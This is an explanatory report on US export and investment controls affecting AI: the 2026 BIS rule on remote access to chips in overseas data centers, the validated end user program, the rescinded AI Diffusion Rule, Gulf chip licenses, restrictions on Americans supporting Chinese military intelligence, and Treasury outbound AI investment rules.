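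Section 744.24 regulates the export, reexport or in-country transfer of chips, depending on how the data center will use them. BIS did not declare that renting out computing is an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the agency's earlier position on cloud services but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

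This choice let BIS act without waiting for Congress. Senator McCormick had argued for his bill by saying that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trained a model remotely. That is a fair description if the license is for remote access itself. But BIS already had authority over the chips and over changes in their use abroad, and it could use that authority to regulate most large rentals. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using rented computing to get around limits on physical shipments.

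The choice also leaves gaps, most clearly in the United States itself. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia, the sale is not an export. Nor is it an in-country transfer, which under the EAR takes place within a foreign country. BIS describes the new control as one on "overseas data centers", so it appears not to cover a Chinese lab that rents 5,000 GPUs in Virginia, though it does cover the same lab if it rents them in Finland. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control both rentals, because it covers foreigners' use of any item under American jurisdiction, including items that have never left the country.

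Computing rented in Virginia may be less of a concern in practice, because American officials can subpoena the operator and an American cloud company has more to lose. Still, it is strange for a control on Chinese access to American computing to be weaker inside the United States than abroad, and this gives Congress a reason to pass the bill even though the rule now exists.

Another gap remains for chips made without listed American technology, which neither the rule nor the bill would cover.

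### Existing contracts and the argument about the past

Data centers that were supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS must grant the license by then, so an operator that applies in late January risks not getting it in time.

An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that regulating a service through the chips that provide it is awkward. The operator already has its chips, so it may not be exporting or transferring anything if it only continues an old contract. BIS can still refuse it the next shipment, but that threat is weaker against a company that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

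Lawyers also dispute some of BIS's claims about the period before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Wiley Rein gives the conventional view that, before this rule, American export controls did not bar a data center from giving remote access to users in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license.

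It is arguable whether the older rules already covered leased chips. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones, and describes the older headquarters test as requiring a license for chips exported "for" Chinese companies. Read broadly, "for" might include chips that a Malaysian operator bought because a Chinese lab had already agreed to lease all of them. That lab looks much like the end user, and nothing like the anonymous cloud customer in the 2009 opinion. However, BIS told the public in 2009 that computing capacity was outside the EAR and repeated the reasoning in 2014, and a large industry then grew on that understanding. If leasing a whole cluster had already made the customer an end user, much of section 744.24 would also have been unnecessary.

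The second argument seems stronger for ordinary rentals. The first has some force where the operator was the buyer in little more than name. A great deal of money depends on which argument applies, because an operator whose earlier deployment was lawful needs only to apply for a license, while one whose deployment was unlawful may also face penalties.

### Megaspeed and the scale of rented computing

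Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, made this subject front-page news. It supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. American officials suspect it of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report in Macau Daily Times, describes both the computing service and the suspected diversion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

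The published figures for Nvidia deals linked to Alice Huang measure different things. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), she reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline beside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a figure of more than $7 billion for the Nvidia chip sales to China that her ties to Jensen Huang made possible. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, a round figure for illustration, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, or roughly 400 times the new threshold in H100s.

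The two accusations are separate. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese lab was, on the conventional view, legal until November 2026, while shipping the chips to China without a license was already illegal. The remote-access rule deals with rentals and would have done nothing about smuggling. But a real rental business can make smuggling harder to detect, because it gives a company a good explanation for buying far more GPUs than its own country needs. An inspector would have to count the machines to find out whether some were missing.

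Other reports confirm that renting was common among Chinese labs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. The same month, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought them to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips in that one contract totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. These cases show that the rule covers important business, but they are only some of the contracts, and rental contracts are private, so the share of Chinese AI training that took place abroad remains uncertain.

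The losses that labs expect may be better evidence of how much they depended on rented computing power. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times in November 2026. This estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule permits small rentals and lets BIS license larger ones. Moonshot may also have reasons to overstate the delay, for example if it wants its own government to find it more chips.

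### Will the customers go elsewhere?

The main argument for the rule is consistency. A lab needs the output of the chips but does not particularly need to own them. If the United States has good reason to stop a Chinese company from installing 10,000 GPUs in Shenzhen, the same reason applies when the company uses 10,000 GPUs in Johor remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made this argument for the Remote Access Security Act, saying that chips outside China were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions in AI. BIS adds that models trained this way could support cyber-espionage or weapons development.

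Supporters of renting can reply that it was the safer way to do business with Chinese labs. A rented chip stays in a third country, where the operator can cut off a customer within minutes, but no one can take back a chip that has been shipped to Shenzhen. The rent also pays for American hardware. The argument goes that if Chinese labs cannot rent Nvidia chips, they will rent another company's, and data centers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf will buy from Huawei to keep them as customers. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to cut off customers. BIS cannot dismiss this concern, because it says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes.

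The strength of the objection depends on supply. Huawei can only take the business if it can make enough good chips, and any it sends to Malaysia are unavailable to labs in China. Data center operators would also have to risk American penalties, because BIS regards Huawei's AI chips as likely products of American technology. Moonshot reportedly expects its releases to take twice as long, which suggests that it could not easily rent equivalent chips from another supplier.

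That argument applies to the next year or two. The threat to leave becomes more credible as Chinese factories improve, and the rule itself increases the reward for a supplier that can offer computing without an American license. In the meantime, BIS can grant licenses where it thinks a refusal would only lose a customer, provided it can identify those cases.

The state also has to find out when a restricted user is renting chips. A GPU in Johor looks the same whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced in late November that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt its tracking software if they operate outside the United States, and the software can support government audits. Tracking can help show that a chip is still in Johor, but officials would need the operator's contracts and customer records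 to learn who is using it. The operator may know only the name of a reseller.

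## What must a data center abroad accept to be approved in advance?

In October 2024 BIS created a program that lets a data center operator abroad receive advanced AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the operator gives the US government its customer list, its security plans and access to its buildings. BIS calls an approved operator a data center validated end user.

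### How approval replaces licenses

The program grew out of an older one for trusted companies in China and India. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an operator can apply if its data center is in a country for which advanced AI chips require a license, unless that country is in Country Group D:5. A chip seller can apply on the operator's behalf. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review each application.

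The operator must name its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevents it. It must also describe its dealings with organizations on American blacklists, and explain how it guards each site, which employees can enter, how it monitors its network, how much computing each use requires and where it buys its equipment.

If the officials approve, BIS sends the operator a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, and adds the operator to a public list in the EAR. Suppose a cloud company in Riyadh plans to fill a data center with servers from three manufacturers. Under ordinary licensing, each manufacturer would have to apply to BIS and wait for an answer. If BIS has approved the cloud company, all three can ship whatever the letter permits once they have the company's written certification that it will follow the rules.

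The approval covers particular sites. The company can move chips to another of its approved sites in Saudi Arabia, but it needs separate permission to sell them to a neighbor or send them abroad. It also may not use them for anything the EAR's end-use controls restrict. Since November 2026 those controls have covered supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, so the remote-access rule applies to approved operators too.

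An operator that BIS turns down can still receive chips under ordinary licenses. BIS expected only about ten applications under the rule, which suggests it had a few very large operators in mind.

### What the operator promises

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to set conditions for each operator based on risk. Its examples included barring people who work for blacklisted organizations, limiting the computing available to "countries of concern" and admitting American inspectors. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule added a standard list of duties in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. BIS never enforced that list, but it is the most detailed public account of what the US government wanted from a foreign data center.

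Among other requirements, server rooms must have no windows, and the operator must have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator must also have procedures to "prevent seizure of chips". Read literally, this would cover seizure by the host government as well as by thieves, though an operator could hardly resist a government.

The operator must meet cybersecurity standards associated with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the program that approves cloud services for US government use. An outside assessor must certify this every year. The operator must also keep usage logs and install systems to detect tampering with the chips.

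The staff rules depend heavily on work history. Anyone who has worked for the Chinese government or military, or for a company on the Entity List, should not get unescorted access. A Malaysian technician who once worked for Huawei would be denied it, regardless of the technician's record. People who have worked for other Chinese companies need extra vetting. An operator might find it hard to apply these rules in a country whose employment law limits questions about past employers.

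Several duties also apply to the operator's parent and subsidiaries. Neither they nor the operator may have research agreements or joint activities with the military and intelligence organizations that the EAR restrict. The operator must also stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. This last requirement gives the United States more control than a chip sale would, because the operator gives up the supplier it would most likely turn to if it later had a dispute with BIS.

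The investment rule goes further, because it uses a control over chips to give foreign companies duties that the United States normally imposes only on its own nationals. The United States restricts its citizens and companies from investing in certain Chinese technology firms. An approved operator, with its parent and subsidiaries, must follow those restrictions as if it were a U.S. person, even if it is a Saudi company with no American owners.

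The 2024 rule requires the operator to report to BIS twice a year on which chips it holds, when they arrived, how it is using them, and what each customer does with them. The operator must also let American officials examine the records, on site if they ask. The 2025 list added an inventory covering the operator's whole corporate group and an account of chips it has lost, broken or resold. Unlike tracking software, such a review can show who is using a chip.

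### What the host government promises

American officials have no police powers in Riyadh or Johor, and a host government could keep inspectors out or order an operator to hand over its machines. BIS therefore considers whether the host government has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An operator that wants approval has to get its government to contact the Commerce and State departments. Officials also look at the country's own export controls, since chips are easier to divert from a country that doesn't check its exports.

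For some operators, the 2025 rule expressly required an arrangement between the two governments. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the operator's approval. This gave the host state a say in a system of American law, but it also meant that an operator that had kept all its promises could lose its approval because of a diplomatic dispute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and limits

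The 2024 program was an exception to license requirements that covered only some countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license for advanced AI chips going anywhere, with exceptions that varied by country.

| Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Eighteen partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Generally no license for companies based in these countries or the United States, if they certified that they would follow certain conditions |
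| Most others, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | An exception for small orders; for larger ones, a license within a national limit, or approval as a validated end user |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | No change to the existing restrictions |

Countries outside the partner group faced fairly tight limits. A buyer there could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year under the small-order exception. Ordinary licenses for a whole country could total 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) through 2027. BIS could double that figure for a government that gave security assurances.

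The rule divided data center approval into two types, universal and national. A company with its headquarters in the United States or a partner country could seek universal approval, a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. Companies from any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5 could seek national approval, which covered one country at a time. A nationally approved company could have up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a country in early 2025, rising to about 5.1 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company's clusters about a year behind the size it expected the most advanced models to require.

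A company with universal approval could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. The total included the computing power of the company's parent and subsidiaries.

Suppose an American cloud company with universal approval owned a million H100s.

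| Location | Limit | Maximum number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All countries other than the United States | 50 percent | 500,000 |
| All countries outside the United States and the partner group | 25 percent | 250,000 |
| Any one country outside that group, such as the UAE | 7 percent | 70,000 |

The company could place only 140,000 of the 250,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the UAE combined, and would need at least four countries to place them all. To put 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, it would have to own about 1.43 million worldwide. The limits therefore favored the largest companies and made growth abroad depend on growth at home.

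Universal approval required American companies to keep half their computing at home, a condition that companies from other countries, such as Britain and Japan, did not face. An American company that didn't apply for universal approval could still build in partner countries. Elsewhere, it would have had to seek national approval or share each country's license limit with everyone else.

### Repealed before anyone had to comply

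Most companies were to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, after protests from foreign governments and the chip industry, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, considers whether that announcement was subject to congressional review.

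The text of the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months. In the meantime, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a replacement, which it had earlier described as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had never enforced it.

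The repeal of the Diffusion Rule probably left the 2024 program in place, because that program came from a separate rule. Removing the Diffusion Rule's changes should restore something close to the original version, with conditions written for each operator. Those changes included the universal and national approvals, their percentages and the standard list of duties. Morrison Foerster names only two parts of the Diffusion Rule that BIS kept, the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

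If the 2024 text is back in force, the program now covers more countries. A country qualifies when BIS requires a license to export advanced AI chips there. Malaysia and four other countries began to qualify in November 2026, so a Malaysian operator that had no use for approval in 2024 now has a good reason to want it.

No data center approval under either version appears to be public. BIS would normally add an approved operator to its public list, so it probably approved few, if any. The Gulf companies that seemed the most obvious candidates got their chips another way.

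### Individual licenses and the Gulf deals

The US government has approved the large Gulf projects through individual licenses, often after political agreements with the host government. An early example was Microsoft's work with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the UAE's rulers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies gave both governments binding assurances about security. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment. In December 2024, Axios reported that American officials had licensed chips for a data center Microsoft ran in the UAE, on condition that Microsoft keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries and from organizations on the Entity List. These terms closely resemble those of the validated end user program, which was then two months old.

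In May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department abandoned the Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced plans with the UAE for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed 50,000 older, slower H100s over three years through ordinary licenses.

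The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. It also promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licenses under the agreement after the UAE made firm plans for such investments. The validated end user program required no such investment. Tying licenses to investment gives a country that can offer tens of billions of dollars an advantage over a poorer country with equally secure data centers.

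An agreement between governments does not itself authorize a shipment, so BIS still has to issue licenses. The volumes made public by November 2025 were much smaller than the figures in the announcements.

| Recipient | When | Licensed volume |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Before 2025 | Chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
| Microsoft in the UAE | September 2025 | Chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s |
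| G42, UAE | November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |

The A100 is a 2020 Nvidia chip with about a third of an H100's TPP. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Humain is an AI company that the Saudi state set up in 2025, and its approval came a day after the US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership. G42's share was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters had reported for it.

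Even so, these licenses were large by the Diffusion Rule's standards. If each GB300 counts for only the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, 35,000 of them come to about 1.3 billion TPP. The license for Humain, a single Saudi company, therefore exceeded the 790 million TPP that the rule would have set aside for ordinary licenses to all of Saudi Arabia through 2027. A nationally approved company could have had about 1.6 billion TPP by the end of 2025. The new system thus gave Humain roughly what the old one might have, without the public list of duties.

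The conditions are harder to compare because the Commerce Department said only that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS has published far more about its terms for chips going to China, including a requirement that the orders not take factory capacity away from American buyers. G42's license may be just as strict, but outsiders cannot check whether it bars Chinese customers altogether or only above some threshold.

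Individual licenses let BIS approve chips in batches and hold back the next batch if the last went badly. But the operator then has to plan a campus that will take years to build without knowing how many chips it will be able to install.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers. Each package combines chips, data center equipment, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Companies must specify which countries a package is for and who will build, own and operate the data centers. In February 2026, American officials promoted the program at an AI summit in New Delhi, along with a plan to include partner countries' companies in the packages.

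The program gives selected packages diplomatic support and help with loans, guarantees and other public financing. The order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a group selling chips to Malaysia would still need a license unless an exemption applied. The order does not set a number of chips for any country.

The 2024 rule relied on foreign demand for American chips to get buyers to accept American conditions, whereas under the exports program the United States competes for that demand, partly by offering finance. A buyer with a subsidized alternative from China can more easily refuse an inspection clause, so the two policies may conflict.

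### What consent is worth when approval can end

Advance approval looks like the easiest form of extraterritorial control to defend, because the operator asks for it, knows the conditions and can decline, and the host government gives its own assurances. An inspector who enters a Saudi data center at the operator's invitation and with the Saudi government's agreement is not imposing American law on Saudi territory in any ordinary sense. The operator also gets faster deliveries and can promise capacity to its customers with more confidence.

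But the operator is negotiating with a government that controls the supply. If no other chips are as good, declining may mean giving up the business. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke an approval on its own authority, which a party to an ordinary contract usually cannot do. Some of the people affected never agreed to anything, such as customers whose use of the data center the operator must describe to a foreign government.

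The duties also depend on the underlying export control. Under the 2024 rule, an operator no longer has to follow the conditions on its chips if BIS stops requiring a license for them in that country. The agreement is therefore better understood as the terms of access to restricted chips. Consent makes those terms easier to enforce and less offensive to the host state, but an operator accepts them because the chips are controlled.

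BIS can revoke an approval even if it has no expiry date. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean makers of memory chips, have large factories in China that depend on American equipment. After the United States restricted such equipment in October 2022, it gave the companies temporary permission to keep receiving it, and in October 2023 BIS made their factories validated end users with no expiry date. BIS revoked that status in 2025. The factories held the older, general kind of approval, but the same provision on revocation applies to data centers.

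On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would end these approvals on December 31. It called them a loophole that gave foreign companies a privilege American-owned factories in China did not have, but it did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions. BIS said it intended to grant licenses for running the existing factories, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. It expected ending the approvals to add about 1,000 license applications a year.

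At the end of December, Reuters reported that the United States had granted both companies annual licenses to bring in equipment during 2026, so the factories did not have to close. The companies could still get equipment, but they now had to apply every year and had lost the assurance that their supply would continue. Their past compliance gave them no right to keep their earlier approval, although their importance to the world's supply of memory chips and South Korea's alliance with the United States probably helped them get the licenses.

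Revocation would disrupt a data center's existing operations more slowly than a chip factory's. A factory constantly needs parts and servicing, so its owner notices within weeks if deliveries stop, while a data center can run for years on the chips it already has. Revocation would stop the data center's expansion at once, but existing customers might see little change until the machines wore out or became outdated. BIS therefore has more influence over an operator that is still growing than over one that has already received most of the chips it wants.

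## How far do American rules bind people and subsidiaries abroad?

The United States has little control over a project that uses no American chips or software, but it can forbid American citizens to work on the project. It can also impose duties on American companies concerning their foreign subsidiaries, and restrict the technology that employees abroad may see. For AI, the main rules are section 744.6 of the EAR, BIS's 2025 guidance on training AI models, the Treasury Department's investment rules, and the EAR's rules on sharing technology with foreign employees.

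### Supporting weapons and military intelligence

Section 744.6 forbids a U.S. person to "support" certain foreign projects without a license from BIS. An American who moves to Paris still has to follow the rule. The definition of a U.S. person also includes anyone in the United States, so the rule applies to a French engineer working in Boston until the engineer moves back to Paris.

*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), restricts support for projects including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and the work of military-intelligence organizations in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes financing a project, negotiating on its behalf, or performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist it.

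These restrictions apply even when no American item is involved. If an American and an Emirati in Dubai work together on a model for a Chinese military-intelligence unit, using entirely foreign technology, only the American needs a license. BIS reviews such license applications with a presumption of denial.

The EAR define military intelligence by reference to the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, a definition that on its face excludes China's civilian Ministry of State Security.

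The 2011 version of the rule, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* in the Code of Federal Regulations, dealt with missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In March 2021, BIS added military intelligence and spelled out what "support" means. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don’t Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* urged companies to build the change into their compliance programs.

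### How BIS extended the rule to chip factories

Congress has listed the subjects on which the government may control Americans' activities in this way. The list, in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4812*, a copy of part of the Export Control Reform Act, has six entries:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
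- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Under the next section of the law, 50 U.S.C. 4813, the government must require Americans to get licenses for activities that may support these things, even when the items involved are outside the EAR.

Neither AI nor chips are on the list. In October 2022 BIS got around this by treating work for advanced Chinese chip factories as possible support for weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.6 lets BIS "inform" Americans that an activity could involve such support and therefore needs a license. BIS can do this in a letter to one company, but it informed every American by putting the notice in the regulations.

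The notice applies to Americans who authorize, deliver or service items that are not subject to the EAR, if they know the items will help make chips at an advanced-chip factory owned by a company that meets the headquarters test. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) pointed out that the new requirements covered Americans even when they worked only with foreign-made items. The rule now exempts clerical work, such as preparing financial documents, and does not cover published information or fundamental research.

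BIS reasoned that advanced chips go into supercomputers, which can help design nuclear weapons and missiles. That is true, but the connection is indirect. The statute refers to activities relating to "specific" weapons, while the notice covers a Chinese factory that makes only phone processors. The same reasoning could support a ban on Americans helping to train any powerful AI model in China, since such a model might also help someone design a weapon. BIS has not imposed such a ban, and an American can generally work for a commercial AI lab in Beijing without a license.

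BIS also has authority it has not used, because the statute covers foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS proposed using more of that authority in July 2024, but as of August 2026 section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence.

### The withdrawals of October 2022

Companies reacted to the notice within days. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, three American makers of chipmaking equipment, began or prepared to pull employees out of Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of memory chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* cites a Wall Street Journal report that "dozens" of support staff left. Fortune (2022) reported that Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop research work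 immediately.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, is not a U.S. person, but many of its employees are. Its managers in the United States told American citizens, green card holders and foreigners living there that they could not provide certain services to advanced factories in China, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*. While ASML was still working out which factories the rule covered, it asked these employees to stop serving any customers in China, the South China Morning Post reported. Because the rule depends on what a person knows about a factory, a cautious employer may withdraw people from more places than the rule requires.

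No one has published a total of the people who stopped work. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month. This gives some idea of how many leaders the rule could affect, but not how many engineers.

It is also hard to tell from the financial figures how much the rule on people reduced sales. Applied Materials expected the October rules to reduce its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, give or take $150 million, according to S&P Global. That is about 6 percent of the $6.8 billion it would otherwise have expected. But the estimate covers lost equipment sales as well as services. The same rules also restricted American machines and spare parts, so Lam's engineers would have had much less to do at Yangtze Memory even without the rule on people. Naura and ASML are better evidence of that rule's effect, because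 their machines were largely foreign.

In October 2023 BIS stopped applying the notice to Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of a list of friendly countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, unless a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 owns most of the employer. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment, so BIS had less need to act through the American staff of Dutch and Japanese companies.

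Whether an American may do a particular job now often depends on the employer. Under the notice, an American who services a Dutch machine at an advanced factory in Shanghai needs a license if employed by Naura, but not if employed by ASML. This exclusion doesn't cover weapons or military intelligence.

The rule also stops applying to people who give up their American citizenship, if they are not permanent residents and stay out of the United States. AMEC, a Shanghai equipment maker, listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese citizen in its April 2025 annual report. A year earlier it had listed Yin as an American.

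### Helping to train an AI model

In its May 2025 *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how its weapons and military-intelligence controls apply to AI. According to the statement, a U.S. person may need a license to provide support or perform a contract, service or job that may assist in training an AI model for a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Unlike the statement's passages about shipping chips, this one does not require the hardware to be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

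That passage probably restricts Americans only when they know the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". The statement introduces the list with this condition, which governs every item, and a policy statement cannot add new prohibitions to section 744.6. Without the condition, the passage would forbid Americans to help train almost any Chinese model.

An American consultant in Singapore who speeds up training software for a Chinese company doesn't need a license if the company's models sort photographs for online shops. If public procurement records later show that a military reconnaissance unit has ordered the company's next model, the consultant can no longer claim not to know about the military use and has to stop or apply for a license.

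The guidance may still deter people whose work is lawful. In it, BIS stated that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in these countries. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) warns the law firm's clients that the guidance, though not a regulation, gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. An American who helps with a training run may now find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen a military use.

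Section 744.6 does not cover the consultant's Singaporean colleagues, but BIS has threatened to put foreign parties like them on the Entity List for such work. Crowell & Moring compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings that the sanctioning country's law does not prohibit them from having.

### Investing in Chinese AI companies

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules (31 CFR part 850), which took effect on January 2, 2025, restrict some of the deals Americans may finance. They cover share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new operations involving companies from China, Hong Kong and Macau that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. The Treasury prohibits some of these deals and requires Americans to notify it of others within 30 days of completion.

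For AI, the duty depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how many arithmetic operations its training took. The Treasury Department set three thresholds for the number of operations.

| AI system the Chinese company develops | American investor's duty |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots | Notify the Treasury |
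| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Do not invest |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Do not invest |
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Do not invest |

DeepSeek-V3 shows where the lines fall. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that it uses to process a given piece of text) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

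6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Based on that model alone, an American could have bought shares in DeepSeek and notified the Treasury afterward. A model trained with about three times as much computation would have made the investment illegal. A deal is also illegal if the company is on the Entity List and does any covered AI work.

Unlike section 744.6, the Treasury's investment rules require a US parent to take "all reasonable steps" to stop its controlled foreign entities from making investments that the parent could not make itself. A controlled foreign entity is generally a company formed abroad in which an American holds more than half of the votes or controls more than half of the board's voting power. The Treasury considers whether the parent has used its shareholder rights, trained the subsidiary's staff and audited its procedures. The parent must also report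 the subsidiary's notifiable deals. The United States therefore regulates a British subsidiary's investments by giving orders to its American parent. Courts have sometimes had to decide the limits of such orders.

The Treasury also forbids Americans to "knowingly direct" a barred deal at a foreign company. The ban covers officers, directors and other executives who use their authority to order or approve the deal. An American partner at a London venture capital firm can comply by staying out of the decision, the documents and the negotiations, and the other partners may still make the deal.

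Several kinds of investment are exempt, including most purchases of publicly traded shares. An American engineer who joins a Chinese lab may also accept stock options as pay.

### The 2025 statute and the proposed AI ban

Congress gave the program a statutory basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act did not immediately change the rules, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), but it ordered the Treasury to write new ones. The rules the Treasury proposed on October 22, 2026 would replace the computing thresholds with a ban on investing in any covered company that develops an AI system. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the new rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt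 many financial investments, such as stock purchases.

In 2024 the Treasury considered covering the whole AI sector but decided against it, because it expected a much greater economic impact and did not want to capture purely commercial systems. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models with a single benchmark. The simpler rule is easier to apply but covers much more, and could bar, for example, an investment in a Chinese maker of robot lawnmowers that develops its own navigation model.

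Under the proposal, American executives at foreign companies would also have to notify the Treasury personally of notifiable deals they direct. The proposal would cover more companies that have left China, because it would count where a company mainly does business even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case, in which the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an American firm's investment after Manus had moved to Singapore.

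The existing rules have produced few filings. The Treasury Department received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In 2024 it had put the theoretical maximum at 318 a year. Investors may have avoided Chinese AI and chip companies, or some may not have reported their deals. The Treasury has been looking into possibly unreported deals.

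The Treasury is taking comments on the proposal until December 7, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the current rules stay in force until the new ones are final, and the act requires final rules by March 13, 2027.

### Showing technology to a foreign colleague

Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export", and a similar rule applies abroad. If an American company's London office shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer, it has made a "deemed reexport" to China. Showing them to a British engineer in London does not count as a further reexport, although the company may have needed a license to send the designs to Britain.

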